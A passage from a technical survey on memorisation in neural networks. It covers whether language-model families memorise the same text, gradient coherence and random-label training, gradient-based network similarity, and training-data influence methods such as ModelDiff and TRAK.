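| Mathematics (OpenWebMath) | 4,700 | 35 |
| Conversations (WildChat) | 4,500 | 106 |

Company emails were an exception for Pythia, with more repeats in the passages it had not memorised. Standard headers and disclaimers probably explain this, since counting runs of 32 tokens restored the usual pattern.

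The evidence on compressible text conflicts. Compressed size was the best predictor of what the student memorised in the distillation study, but the weakest predictor in the later study, where it did little better than chance on web text. The later study removed near-duplicates and every passage the model could already complete before fine-tuning, so much of the apparent effect of compressibility may come from formulaic text that the models had learned earlier or could guess. The distillation study does not report removing such passages. This makes the lack of overlap even stranger, because three competent language models should all be able to complete some of the same boilerplate.

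Families also differ in their pretraining data. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith could check this data only for Pythia, whose pretraining data is public. Passages that were easy for Pythia to predict before fine-tuning contained phrases that were far more common in that data. Different passages would be easy for a family with different pretraining data, and this could produce genuine differences in what it memorises. It would also explain part of the strong agreement within families, whose members usually share pretraining data.

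The same study trained a classifier to predict, before fine-tuning, which passages a model would memorise. It measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a passage the model memorised above one it did not. A classifier trained on one model family and applied to another had an average AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.96 within a family. Most of the classifier's inputs, such as the loss on each passage, come from the model whose memorisation it predicts. The result therefore shows that models tend to memorise passages that are easy for them. Different passages could still be easy for different families, which is consistent with the report of no overlap.

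Predictions from the text alone give better evidence of whether models memorise the same examples. On conversations, compressed size and the number of duplicates predicted memorisation with an AUC of about 0.95 in Pythia, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2. These features don't depend on a model's weights, so the three families very probably memorised many of the same conversations. On web text with duplicates removed, model-specific features mattered much more, so the families could have memorised different examples, but this doesn't make zero overlap any easier to explain.

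*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) compared 20 models from six families. In every family, larger models memorised more. In most families, code and other highly structured text made up the largest share of what the models memorised, although larger models also memorised more ordinary prose. The memorised text had a similar distribution of token frequencies across families, except in StarCoder, which was trained only on code. Frequency alone does not determine whether a sequence is memorised, since the models memorised some rare sequences and failed to memorise some common ones.

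Memorisation rates differed up to a hundredfold between model families. StarCoder memorised nearly 10 per cent of the sequences tested, while the first OLMo models memorised the least. Chen and colleagues attribute these differences largely to the training data. They also found that the attention heads most important for reproducing memorised text were distributed across the layers more similarly within a family than between families. Two models could therefore memorise the same kinds of text but retrieve it using attention heads in different layers.

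This study tested each model family on its own training data, so it cannot show whether any two families memorised the same passages. It also cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of data, because both differ between families. The present evidence best supports repetition and earlier training as causes of what a model memorises. Tokenisation can distort the measured overlap and may also affect memorisation itself. Architecture may also matter, but no experiment described here isolates its effect.

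### When shared text points to shared data

Two models that reproduce the same passage may have trained on the same dataset. The strength of this evidence depends first on how likely a model is to produce the passage without having seen it.

After fine-tuning, Pythia 12B had a perplexity of 15.7 on web text it had not trained on, which corresponds to a typical probability of 6.4 per cent per token, or about 10⁻⁶⁰ for 50 tokens. A standard legal notice might have a probability of 91 per cent per token, or about 0.9 per cent for 50 tokens, which is above the 0.1 per cent threshold that Cooper and colleagues use. A 50-token match is therefore very strong evidence of memorisation for ordinary prose but poor evidence for boilerplate. Longer matches are stronger evidence if the added text is also hard to predict.

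If two models both reproduce a long, unpredictable passage, both almost certainly learned it from a copy, though not necessarily from the same collection. Famous novels, religious texts and software licences appear many times in any large sample of the web, so two developers who gathered data separately would still end up with many of the same texts. Popular books would also be repeated most often in both collections, which alone could make two models reproduce the same books to similar degrees. The agreement between commercial models is therefore limited evidence of a common source.

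Errors and omissions specific to one copy of a text are better evidence. If two models reproduce the same scanning error or omit the same paragraph, they probably learned from copies with a common origin. The evidence is stronger if only one known collection contains that version, and if models known not to have trained on that collection do not reproduce it.

A model can also memorise a text by training on another model's output. Borkar and colleagues trained a student model on passages that each combined a real 50-token opening with a continuation written by a teacher model. Where the teacher had memorised the original, its continuation was a copy. The student reproduced 50 passages that the teacher had memorised but that an ordinarily fine-tuned model of the same size had not. Developers often train on text generated by other models, so matching passages may be evidence of a link between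 two models without showing that both trained on the original documents.

The absence of shared memorised text is much weaker evidence about two models' training data than its presence. Pythia 1.4B reproduced fewer than 0.2 per cent of the passages it had seen four times in fine-tuning. Two models trained on exactly the same data can have very few memorised passages in common because each memorises so little.

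## How gradients explain shared learning and differing memorisation

Networks trained on true labels largely agree on new images, while networks that have memorised the same random labels do not. This may be because each training step adds up the gradients of many examples. If those gradients reinforce one another, training pushes every network strongly towards the same pattern, whatever its seed, but if they cancel, the final function depends more on the network's initial weights.

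### The hunting stage

Gu and Tresp looked for this difference with a simple measure. For an image x with M pixel values, they added up how fast the loss L changes with each one, ignoring the sign:

G(x) = |∂L/∂x₁| + |∂L/∂x₂| + … + |∂L/∂x_M|.

They averaged G over all the training images and tracked the average by epoch. The networks were copies of VGG11, trained on CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 with a constant step size.

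The network began to fit true labels immediately. When trained on random labels, it first went through what Gu and Tresp call a hunting stage, in which gradients were small and accuracy hardly improved. The gradients then grew and the network fitted the random labels quickly. VGG13 and ResNet32 behaved the same way.

Gu and Tresp then trained VGG11 from ten seeds on each set of labels. The curves for accuracy and gradient size were similar across runs with true labels but clearly differed across runs with random labels. These curves only summarise training, so two runs could have the same curves but learn different functions, or leave the hunting stage at different times but learn similar functions.

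### Why gradients add up or cancel

Gu and Tresp's explanation has four steps:

1. Similar images produce similar activations in the network.
2. If similar images have the same label, their gradients push the weights in similar directions. The pushes add up, and the weights change quickly.
3. If similar images have different random labels, the pushes partly cancel, and the weights change slowly.
4. After several epochs, the network has built features that group unlike images with the same random label. The pushes become consistent again, and fast fitting begins.

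The difference in speed can be large. Suppose each of the 128 gradients in a batch has length 1. If they all point the same way, their sum has length 128. If they are all at right angles to each other, their sum has length √128, or about 11.3. *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization* (2020) points out that strongly opposed gradients are rare in high-dimensional spaces, so right angles are a better baseline than opposite directions.

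Between these extremes, if the average cosine similarity between pairs is c, the sum of m gradients has length

√(m + m(m − 1)c).

For a batch of 128, c = 0.01 gives a length of 17.0, and c = 0.1 gives 41.9.

A calculation for the last layer shows how labels affect c. The gradient there is the product of an example's features and its error, which is the predicted probabilities minus the label. The cosine similarity of two examples' gradients is therefore the similarity of their features times the similarity of their errors. At the start of training, a ten-class network gives each class a probability of about 10 per cent. Two examples with the same label then have identical errors, with a similarity of 1. Two with different labels have errors such as (−0.9, 0.1, 0.1, …) and (0.1, −0.9, 0.1, …), with a similarity of −1/9.

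If the classes are equally common, one pair in ten shares a label. Let s be the average similarity of features for pairs with the same label, and d the average for pairs with different labels. Then

c = 0.1 × s + 0.9 × (−1/9) × d = (s − d)/10.

With random labels, images that share a label are no more alike than other images, so s = d and c = 0. With true labels, images that share a label are more alike. If s is 0.6 and d is 0.5, c is 0.01, which makes the batch's combined gradient 50 per cent longer. When a network has learned to group images by their random labels, s is also greater than d, so its gradients can start to add up later.

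### What the measurement leaves open

Gu and Tresp measured gradients with respect to pixels, but their explanation concerns gradients with respect to weights. They argue that large pixel gradients largely correspond to large weight gradients, because both depend on the same gradients in the intermediate layers. This correspondence is loose, because multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the function and its pixel gradients unchanged but makes the gradients for the incoming weights ten times smaller.

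The measure also can't detect cancellation between images. If one image's gradient would raise a weight and another's would lower it by the same amount, the two sum to zero even though neither is small. Gu and Tresp took absolute values for each image before averaging, so nothing could cancel. The small values in the hunting stage show more directly that the network's output hardly changed when the pixels did. Cancellation could have caused this by keeping the weights close to their starting values, but the experiment doesn't establish that it did.

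Gu and Tresp conjecture that runs on random labels take different paths because training passes many saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. The path would then depend on which way the network leaves each one. They did not test for saddle points.

In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) searched for the point in training when runs become bound for different outcomes. Yunis trained several small networks on ordinary data, then split each run into copies that saw the remaining data in different orders. Copies that split early ended in separate low-loss regions, while those that split later ended in the same one. But the curvature of the loss surface showed no distinct change at the point where this result switched, so runs probably separate gradually, though the separation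 might be more abrupt with random labels.

### The theory of coherent gradients

A more direct approach compares the weight gradients of different examples. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed that this explains why networks generalise when they could have memorised. Suppose two examples each have two equally good ways to lower their loss, one specific to the example and one that they share. The sum of their gradients is

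g = g_a + g_b + 2g_shared.

The shared direction is twice as strong, so training changes the weights most in the way that helps both examples. It is also more stable, because removing one example weakens it but does not eliminate it.

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, give an example with a network that multiplies each of six input features by a weight and adds the results. There are four training examples, with labels of 1 or −1, and a fifth example held out for testing. Each of the five has a feature of its own that equals its label. In the "real" dataset, the sixth feature also equals the label for every example. In the "random" dataset, the sixth feature is always zero.

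If the weights start at zero, training on the real data gives the shared feature a weight of 0.8 and each training example's own feature a weight of 0.2. Giving every individual feature a weight of 1 would fit both datasets, but the shared feature receives four gradient contributions for every one that an individual feature receives.

Suppose instead that the starting weights are random, with a standard deviation of 0.1. After training, every network fits its four training examples perfectly, whether the data are real or random. With the real data, the output for a held-out example with label 1 averages 0.8 across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.11, so almost every network gets the sign right. With the random data, the output is the starting weight of a feature that never appeared in training. It averages 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so two networks agree on the sign only half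 the time.

### Measuring coherence

Gradient coherence is the degree to which different examples push the weights in the same direction. For m examples with gradients g₁, …, g_m, Chatterjee and Zielinski measure it as

coherence = m × ‖mean of the gᵢ‖² / mean of the ‖gᵢ‖².

The result is roughly how many examples a small step along one example's gradient helps, counting that example. It is 1 if all the gradients are at right angles to each other and m if they are identical. In the small dataset with a shared feature, it is 2.5.

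Chatterjee and Zielinski trained one ResNet-50 on ImageNet and another on the same labels with random noise in place of the images. They measured coherence on samples of 50,000 examples. On real images, coherence began near 1, peaked at about 40 in the first few epochs, and returned to about 1 once the network had fitted the data. On noise, it usually stayed below 5.

Even a coherence of 40 reflects very weak alignment. If the gradients have equal lengths, it corresponds to an average cosine similarity of 0.0008. In a batch of 128, that would lengthen the combined gradient from 11.3 to 11.9 times the length of a single example's gradient. But the effect of a shared direction accumulates because it recurs in batch after batch, while the directions specific to individual examples change.

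Coherence may also explain why networks trained from different seeds learn examples in a similar order. Chatterjee and Zielinski selected 500,000 ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 reliably learned early and another 500,000 that it reliably learned late. Coherence was much higher for the early group. Yet when they trained a network on a single photograph, it took no fewer steps to fit one from the early group than one from the late group. This suggests that early examples are easy because of what they have in common with others. A network trained only on the late group correctly classified 17 per cent of held-out photographs of the early kind, compared with 71 per cent for a network trained on the early group.

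Partly random labels gave a similar result. Chatterjee trained a network with one hidden layer on 60,000 handwritten digits, randomising anywhere from none to all of the labels. It learned correctly labelled digits faster than mislabelled ones. With a quarter or half of the labels randomised, most of the fall in loss came at first from the correctly labelled digits, then from the mislabelled ones once the network had fitted the others. Chatterjee estimated these contributions from only 400 examples and 600 weights, and calls the evidence from the first few steps "somewhat significant but not overwhelmingly so".

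In a related earlier experiment, Arpit and colleagues measured how the average loss after later training steps would change if they altered the pixels of one training example. Only some examples had a large effect when the data were real digits, but nearly all did when the data were random, as one would expect if no other example contained the same information.

Yunis reports that training on true labels leaves the final weight matrices dominated by relatively few directions, and that the main directions of neighbouring layers line up. Training on random labels produces many more important directions, and these do not line up between layers. This fits the idea that shared gradients repeatedly strengthen a few directions, while memorising requires many.

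### Removing the weak directions

To test whether weak gradient directions cause memorising, Chatterjee and Zielinski divided each batch into three groups of 256 examples and calculated the average gradient of each group. They updated each weight using the median of the three values instead of their mean. The median removes a strong push on a weight that comes from only one group, but keeps some of a push that at least two groups share.

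| ImageNet images replaced by noise | Ordinary training: gap between training and test accuracy | Median of three groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 percentage points | 43.3 percentage points |
| Half | 77.1 percentage points | 25.9 percentage points |
| All | Network memorised the training set | Network could not fit the training set |

When half the images were replaced with noise, a network trained with the median rule learned the real photographs but not the noise. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because only the way of combining gradients changed. But on ordinary ImageNet, the gap fell by only about 4 points. Either weak directions cause little of the gap on real data, or groups of 256 leave too many of them in place.

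A separate experiment supports the idea that direction matters as well as size. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) examines training with step sizes close to the largest that keep it stable, where a group of outlying examples can have a disproportionate influence. That influence collapsed when the experimenters randomised the outliers' directions but kept them equally far away.

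### High coherence without a pattern

*Making Coherence Out of Nothing At All* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2020) reports coherence in the hundreds for networks trained on ImageNet photographs with completely random labels. Coherence should stay near 1 if memorising meant fitting each example separately. The photographs still have edges and textures in common, which could account for some of this coherence. Arpit and colleagues found that some images were consistently easier than others with random labels, which also suggests that the network was using shared patterns.

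Shared image structure can't explain every case, because coherence can be high even when the images are noise:

| Network and images | Peak coherence, 50,000 examples |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, photographs | About 40 |
| ResNet-50, noise | Usually below 5 |
| AlexNet, photographs | More than 80 |
| AlexNet, noise | About 40 |

AlexNet's coherence on noise matched ResNet-50's on photographs. Chatterjee and Zielinski measured each layer separately and found that AlexNet's first layer had a coherence of about 1 on noise, much lower than on photographs, but its last layers had similar coherence on both.

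They explain this with a network that memorises four examples in its first layer. Each example's gradient changes a different first-layer weight, so coherence there is 1. The first layer's output already matches the label, so all four gradients amplify it in the next layer, where coherence is 4, the maximum. A high average over the whole network can therefore hide a layer that fits examples one at a time, and high coherence in a late layer doesn't show that its input generalises.

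The mathematical link to generalisation is also weak. Chatterjee and Zielinski prove an upper limit on the gap between training and test loss that depends on coherence through √(1 − α), where α is coherence divided by the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples, this factor is 0.9996 for a coherence of 40 and 0.99995 for a coherence of 5. The limit is therefore almost the same for real photographs and noise, and Chatterjee and Zielinski describe it as useful only qualitatively. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) quotes an earlier conclusion from the same line of research that the connection between gradient alignment and generalisation "is complicated".

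### Alignment with the weights

Comparing gradients across a large dataset takes a lot of memory. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2025), in *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks*, instead compare each example's gradient with the network's current weights:

γᵢ = cosine similarity between −gᵢ and w.

The minus sign gives the direction that lowers the loss. They use only the last layer, where the calculation adds about 2.5 seconds to an epoch of ImageNet training. Their overall score is

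gradient-weight alignment = mean of the γᵢ / (excess kurtosis + 1.2).

Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, so the score falls if a few examples have extreme values.

In one test on CIFAR-10 with partly wrong labels, the network began to overfit. The score had a rank correlation of 0.97 with held-out accuracy and 0.56 with training accuracy. Gradient size had correlations of 0.24 and 0.90 respectively. Gradient size may therefore reflect how well a network fits its training data more than whether it has found a general pattern, which is another reason for caution about Gu and Tresp's curves.

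With completely random labels, the mean alignment was close to zero at first. The score rose sharply as the network began to memorise, then declined even though the mean stayed high. The delay before the rise resembles the hunting stage. Hölzl and colleagues suggest that the rise and fall is a recognisable sign of memorising.

The rise itself needs no pattern in the labels. In the last layer, ignoring biases, the dot product behind γᵢ works out as

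−gᵢ · w = score of the correct class − average score of all classes, weighted by their predicted probabilities.

This is positive whenever the network favours the label it was trained on. So once a network has fitted its training set, every example has positive alignment, even if the labels are random. The network's last-layer gradients must also be somewhat coherent, because they all have a component in the direction of the weights. For example, if the mean alignment is 0.2, the average cosine similarity between pairs of gradients is at least 0.04. This agrees with the high coherence in AlexNet's last layers.

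### Memorising is faster in larger datasets

If random-label examples had gradients at right angles and the network stored each one separately, adding more examples should not change how often it needs to see each one. Attri and Guth found that it does. They trained convolutional networks on between 3,125 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, in batches of 108 with a fixed step size, and recorded how many epochs, and therefore how many presentations of each image, it took to reach 95 per cent training accuracy. The results fitted

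t(n) = a + b/n,

where n is the number of training images. The value of b was nearly the same in all three conditions, between 72,000 and 78,000. The last two columns below use b = 75,000.

| Training data | a | Presentations per image, n = 3,125 | Presentations per image, n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 10.3 | 34 | 12 |
| Random labels | 34.7 | 59 | 36 |
| Random pixels | 29.4 | 53 | 31 |

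A decrease is unsurprising with true labels, because each new photograph of a ship helps the network recognise others. But the network also needed fewer presentations of each image when the labels were random, so that one image's label could not help predict another's. The same happened with random pixels, so the benefit does not depend on edges or textures. Attri and Guth conclude that networks do not memorise examples independently of one another.

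Multiplying the formula by n gives the total number of presentations, a·n + b, which is a constant number per image plus a fixed total of about 75,000. At 108 images per step, that fixed total is about 700 training steps, whatever the size of the dataset and whether or not there is a pattern to learn. The reason may be that the network needs those steps to reach a state in which it can fit labels quickly, and a larger dataset provides them in fewer epochs. Yu and Guth's experiments with successive random-label tasks also suggest this, because part of the benefit of the earlier task came from larger weights in the last layer.

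On this reading, examples share the training that prepares the network, but storing one arbitrary label need not make another easier to store. This still contradicts the idea that the network fits each example separately from start to finish. It also shows that faster training doesn't necessarily mean there is a shared pattern in the data.

The formula may not hold in other settings. Attri and Guth ran each combination of settings once and present the fit only as a summary of their data. When they increased the batch size and step size along with the dataset, networks did not fully memorise the larger sets of random pixels within 100 epochs. Arpit and colleagues had found the opposite trend in fully connected networks, where larger sets of noise images took more epochs to fit. Competition for limited capacity could explain the difference, since both studies found that larger random datasets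 require more of a network. Attri and Guth suggest measuring gradient alignment to find out how the examples interact.

### Linking coherence to agreement between networks

None of these experiments measures gradient coherence and agreement on new inputs in the same set of networks. A suitable test could use CIFAR-10:

1. Train at least ten seeds at each of several levels of label randomisation, from none to all.
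2. Record coherence separately for each layer, at matching values of the training loss.
3. Measure how much the networks agree on unseen images, corrected for accuracy.
4. Repeat the training with the median rule, which suppresses weak gradient directions.
5. Compare the resulting networks with ordinary ones stopped early at the same test accuracy.

The first three steps alone would probably show that coherence and agreement fall together, but randomising labels also lowers accuracy, which could explain both declines. It is more informative to compare networks trained with the median rule to ordinary networks of equal accuracy. If weak directions make networks differ, the median-rule networks should agree more. If they don't, coherence may affect agreement only by making networks more accurate. Partly random labels are best for this test, because the median rule may prevent a network from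 fitting completely random ones.

Testing the saddle-point conjecture requires a different experiment. Researchers could copy a random-label network at several points during and after the hunting stage, train the copies further on differently ordered data, and compare their predictions on new images. If copies made during the hunting stage end up computing different functions but copies made just after it do not, the hunting stage is when the network settles on one of many possible ways to memorise.

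## Comparing networks through gradients and training-data influence

Researchers can also compare the gradients of trained networks. An activation vector shows where a network places an input at some layer. The gradient of the loss with respect to that vector shows how small changes to the vector would affect the loss, which depends on how the later layers use it. Two networks can therefore have identical activations at a layer but different gradients.

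### Combining features and gradients

*Similarity of Neural Networks with Gradients* (Tang, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) combines activations and gradients into one similarity score. For a chosen layer, let fᵢ be the activation vector for input i and gᵢ the gradient of the loss with respect to that vector.

1. Compute the dot product fᵢ·fⱼ for every pair of inputs. The resulting table is the feature kernel.
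2. Compute gᵢ·gⱼ for every pair, which gives the gradient kernel.
3. Multiply the two tables entry by entry, so that Kᵢⱼ = (fᵢ·fⱼ)(gᵢ·gⱼ).
4. Do the same for the second network, and compare the two products using CKA.

This method needs no true labels, because it averages the loss gradient over the possible labels, weighted by a flattened version of the network's predicted probabilities. Without the flattening, the average would be exactly zero. Tang and colleagues flatten a prediction by taking square roots and rescaling, which turns (0.9, 0.1) into (0.75, 0.25). The gradient with respect to the class scores is the original prediction minus the flattened one, here (0.15, −0.15). For a prediction of (0.999, 0.001), the difference is only about 0.03, so inputs on which a network is almost certain contribute very little.

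Suppose two networks have the same two hidden units, one that detects stripes and one that detects orange colouring. The first network's later layers classify animals as striped or not, and the second's classify them as orange or not.

| Input | Features in both networks | Gradient, stripes network | Gradient, colour network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Zebra | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
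| Fox | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |

(The gradients leave out a common factor, which CKA ignores.) The feature kernels are identical, so their CKA is 1. The tiger and the zebra have a feature dot product of 1. Their gradient dot product is 1 in the stripes network and −1 in the colour network, so the combined entries are 1 and −1. For the tiger and the fox, the signs are the other way round. The zebra and the fox have no features in common, so their entry is 0 in both. With the diagonal entries, the combined kernels are

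stripes: (2, 1, −1; 1, 1, 0; −1, 0, 1)  colour: (2, −1, 1; −1, 1, 0; 1, 0, 1).

After centring, their CKA is 90/522, or about 0.17. The gradient kernels alone would score 0.25.

In this example, comparing the networks' predictions would have shown the difference just as well. With a single output and a linear last step, the gradients vary between inputs only through the predictions. Gradients can provide more information in earlier layers, where they also depend on which later units are active.

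Tang and colleagues tested the method on 33 networks: ten copies of ResNet-18 and one ResNet-50 for each of three datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). With features alone, networks trained on the same dataset scored high, but the scores between datasets made little sense. The combined kernel gave all three results the researchers expected. Networks trained on the same dataset were most alike, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks were more similar to each other than to SVHN networks, and SVHN networks were closer to CIFAR-10 networks, which also have ten classes, than to CIFAR-100 networks.

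The CKA scores between datasets should be interpreted cautiously because the images in one dataset don't correspond to those in another. Tang and colleagues randomly combined each dataset's images into a fixed number of groups to make the kernels the same size, but this doesn't pair the images. CKA can then reflect only overall properties of each kernel, such as how many directions it varies in. The method is more reliable when both networks process the same probe set.

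### The neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel uses gradients with respect to the weights instead of the activations. For a network with one output f, it is

K(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂w)(∂f(x′)/∂w), summed over every weight w.

A large entry means that a small training step on x′ would also change the output for x. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, start from an earlier theorem by Domingos that extends this to a whole training run. If training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps, then

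final f(x) = starting f(x) − (1/N) Σₙ ∫ Kₜ(x, xₙ) · ℓ′ₙ(t) dt,

where ℓ′ₙ(t) is the rate at which the loss on training example n changes with the network's output at time t. Each training example therefore affects the output for x in proportion to how wrong the network is on that example and how closely the two gradients align. Guo and colleagues derive approximate versions for training in random batches.

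Comparing two tangent kernels with CKA tests whether learning from one input would affect other inputs in the same way in both networks. But two networks that compute the same function can have different tangent kernels. For positive inputs, a ReLU unit with positive incoming weight w, outgoing weight a and no bias adds (a² + w²)xx′ to the kernel. Changing w from 1 to 10 and a from 3 to 0.3 leaves the function unchanged but raises this term from 10xx′ to about 100xx′. CKA ignores the kernel's overall scale, but rescaling only some units can change the relative sizes of the kernel's entries, which CKA does not ignore.

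In the limit of infinitely wide networks, the tangent kernel stays fixed during training, so it contains no information about what a network has learned. In networks of ordinary width it changes, and Guo and colleagues found that it comes to reflect the classes. They used CKA to compare it with a kernel that records which inputs share a label, and the similarity score tracked training progress across architectures. Comparisons should therefore use networks at the same stage of training.

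The main obstacle to comparing weight gradients is the memory and computation they require. With 10 million weights and 10,000 inputs, the gradients for a single output contain 100 billion numbers, or 400 gigabytes at four bytes each. For the same inputs, gradients with respect to the activations of a 512-unit layer contain about 5 million numbers. Tang and colleagues also note that activation gradients need only one backward pass per batch, while separate weight gradients can need one per input.

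### Comparing networks by their use of training data

Influence is the effect that a training example has on a network's output for another input. For each test input, researchers can estimate a vector of influences, with one entry per training example. Entry 5,000 refers to training example 5,000 whatever the architecture, so researchers can compare two networks' vectors without first matching their units. They can also compare a neural network with a decision tree, which has no hidden layers.

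Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *MODELDIFF*, estimate these vectors using datamodels. A datamodel predicts how a network would respond to one test input if trained on only part of the data. To fit one, they train many networks on random halves of the training set and record how strongly each favours the correct class for that input. They then use linear regression to find a weight θᵢ for each training example, so that the sum of the included examples' weights predicts the recorded value. A penalty on the total size of the weights keeps most of them at zero. Feldman and Zhang's memorisation score is closely related, but measures how a training example affects the network's prediction for that same example.

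ModelDiff uses the vectors to find out how two training procedures differ:

1. Estimate an influence vector for every test input under each procedure, and scale each vector to length 1.
2. From the first procedure's vector θ, subtract the part that points along the second's vector φ. The remainder is θ − (θ·φ)φ.
3. Use principal component analysis to find the main directions in which these remainders vary. Each direction is a weighted combination of training examples that matters more under the first procedure.
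4. Collect the test inputs whose remainders align best with a direction, and look for a feature they have in common.
5. Add that feature to other images and measure how the predictions change under each procedure.

Suppose only two training images matter for a test photograph of a cat, one with a similar pose and one with similar fur. If the first procedure's vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the second's is (1, 0), subtracting the first vector's projection onto the second leaves (0, 0.8), which corresponds to the image with similar fur.

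In one case study, Shah and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on Living17, a set of photographs of 17 kinds of animal, with and without data augmentation (random cropping and flipping). Average accuracy was about 89 per cent with augmentation and 81 per cent without. One direction corresponded to salamanders with yellow spots, which suggested that the augmented networks relied more on the spots. When the researchers overlaid faint yellow dots on all the test images, the average probability of "salamander" rose by 14 percentage points in networks trained with augmentation and by 2 in those trained without it. Another direction corresponded to spiders on webs. Adding a web pattern raised the probability of "spider" by 11 to 15 points with augmentation (the paper gives several figures) and by 1 point without.

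In the last step, the researchers changed the suspected feature and measured the result, so the evidence is more than a correlation. Influence can also reveal differences that predictions on the original test set miss. When Shah and colleagues kept only the test images on which the two procedures usually gave the same answer, they recovered almost the same two directions, with cosine similarities above 0.99. In a separate study of pretraining, one direction was less stable, with a cosine similarity of 0.74.

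The average cosine similarity between two training procedures' influence vectors gives an overall similarity score. In two comparisons, how a network was trained affected its use of the data more than its size did. On a bird-classification task, pretrained ResNet-50s were more similar to pretrained ResNet-18s than to ResNet-50s trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, changing the step size and batch size made more difference than making the network narrower.

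These comparisons used 50,000 to 120,000 trained networks per procedure, but a tenth as many may be enough. On the bird task, vectors estimated from 5,000 networks had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 with those estimated from 50,000.

### Estimating influence from gradients

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, replace most of that retraining with a calculation based on weight gradients:

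1. Treat a trained network as if its output were a linear function of its weights near their final values. Each example is then described by its weight gradient.
2. Multiply every gradient by the same random matrix to shorten it to a few thousand numbers. This approximately preserves the dot products between gradients.
3. Calculate the influence of each training example from the shortened gradients.
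4. Average the results over several networks, each trained on a random part of the data.
5. Set small scores to zero and shrink the others slightly.

For one network, the score of training example i for test input z is

score = φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ · (1 − pᵢ),

where φ is a shortened gradient, Φ contains those of all the training examples, and pᵢ is the probability that the network gives example i's correct label. Without the middle term, φ(z)ᵀφᵢ would be approximately an entry of the tangent kernel. The middle term corrects for overlap between training examples. For instance, if the training set consisted of ten identical examples, each would get a tenth of the credit. The last factor gives less weight to examples that the network already fits well.

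Park and colleagues tested TRAK's scores by retraining networks on 100 random halves of the data and checking how well the scores predicted the order of the results. On CIFAR-10, scores from 100 separate training runs had an average rank correlation of 0.355 with the results. Using 100 saved versions from five runs gave 0.329, which kept most of the benefit with a twentieth of the training. Replacing datamodels with TRAK reduced the computation ModelDiff needed by a factor of at least 100 without making it less effective.

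Even so, TRAK and datamodels don't give interchangeable vectors. Their scores for individual training examples had a rank correlation of only 0.26, even with 100 networks and only the examples to which the datamodel gave some weight. Two networks should therefore be compared using the same method, because much of the difference between a TRAK vector and a datamodel vector could come from the methods rather than the networks.

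### Do the scores survive a change of seed?

Two runs of the same procedure may give the same training example different influence scores. *F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) tested TRAK and two other methods. Influence functions use the gradient and curvature of the loss at the end of training to estimate the effect of giving an example slightly less weight. TracIn sums the dot products between a training example's gradient and a test input's gradient at several points during training.

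Panda and colleagues trained a small network on part of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and varied the order of the data. All three methods were inconsistent across runs about which examples were influential, as measured by the Jaccard similarity between the sets they selected. Swapping the first two examples of one class greatly changed the first example's influence score.

An earlier study, *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (Zheng and Jiang, 2022), seems to contradict this. Zheng and Jiang used influence functions to score 6,920 film-review sentences by how much each affected the prediction of its own label. The rankings from three seeds had correlations of 0.98 to 0.99, so they used a single trained network to calculate the scores for the rest of the study.

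Several differences in design could explain the conflict. Zheng and Jiang started every run from the same pretrained language model, DistilBERT, and froze the word embeddings and the first four of its six layers, so their networks shared most of their weights regardless of the seed. They also measured self-influence, which depends largely on how unusual a sentence is compared with the rest of the data. That is mostly a property of the dataset, so self-influence should vary less between seeds than one example's influence on a different input.

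The two studies also measured stability differently. A rank correlation covers the whole dataset, including the many sentences with scores at or near zero, while Jaccard similarity depends on which examples are selected. If scores from two runs followed a bell curve with a correlation of 0.98, the top 1 per cent in each run would have a Jaccard similarity of only about 0.65. This could explain part of the gap, but probably not very low overlap. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. The high correlations are good evidence that self-influence is stable when most of a pretrained network is frozen, but they don't show that influence vectors in general are stable.

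Panda and colleagues propose f-INE, a score for a training example's influence on a test input that needs only one training run. At many points in the run, they measure how well the test input's gradient aligns with the average gradient of a batch that includes the example, and with that of a batch that does not. The score measures how easily the two sets of values can be told apart. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with three seeds, f-INE scores varied 64 per cent less, relative to their average size, than those of LESS, a version of TracIn for language models. The comparison may favour f-INE, because dividing by the average makes scores near zero look unstable, and f-INE is less likely to produce such scores because it keeps the largest value it finds over many thresholds.

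Averaging over runs is a simpler remedy. Suppose scores vary between training examples with variance s, and each run adds independent noise with variance v. Two sets of scores, each averaged over m runs, then have a correlation of s/(s + v/m). If s and v are equal, the correlation is 0.5 for single runs and 0.91 for averages of ten. The correlation between runs of the same architecture sets the ceiling for a comparison of two architectures, so in this example a correlation of 0.5 between single runs of two architectures might mean that they use the data in exactly the same way.

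### Influence on the spread of outcomes

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats variation between seeds as part of what the training data determine, rather than as noise to be averaged away. Each run is a draw from a distribution of possible networks, and the method predicts how removing some of the data would change that whole distribution.

The change can be measured in several ways. Mean influence is the change in the average output, and variance influence is the change in how much the output varies between runs. Wasserstein influence covers both, by measuring how far the outputs would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two bell curves, this distance is

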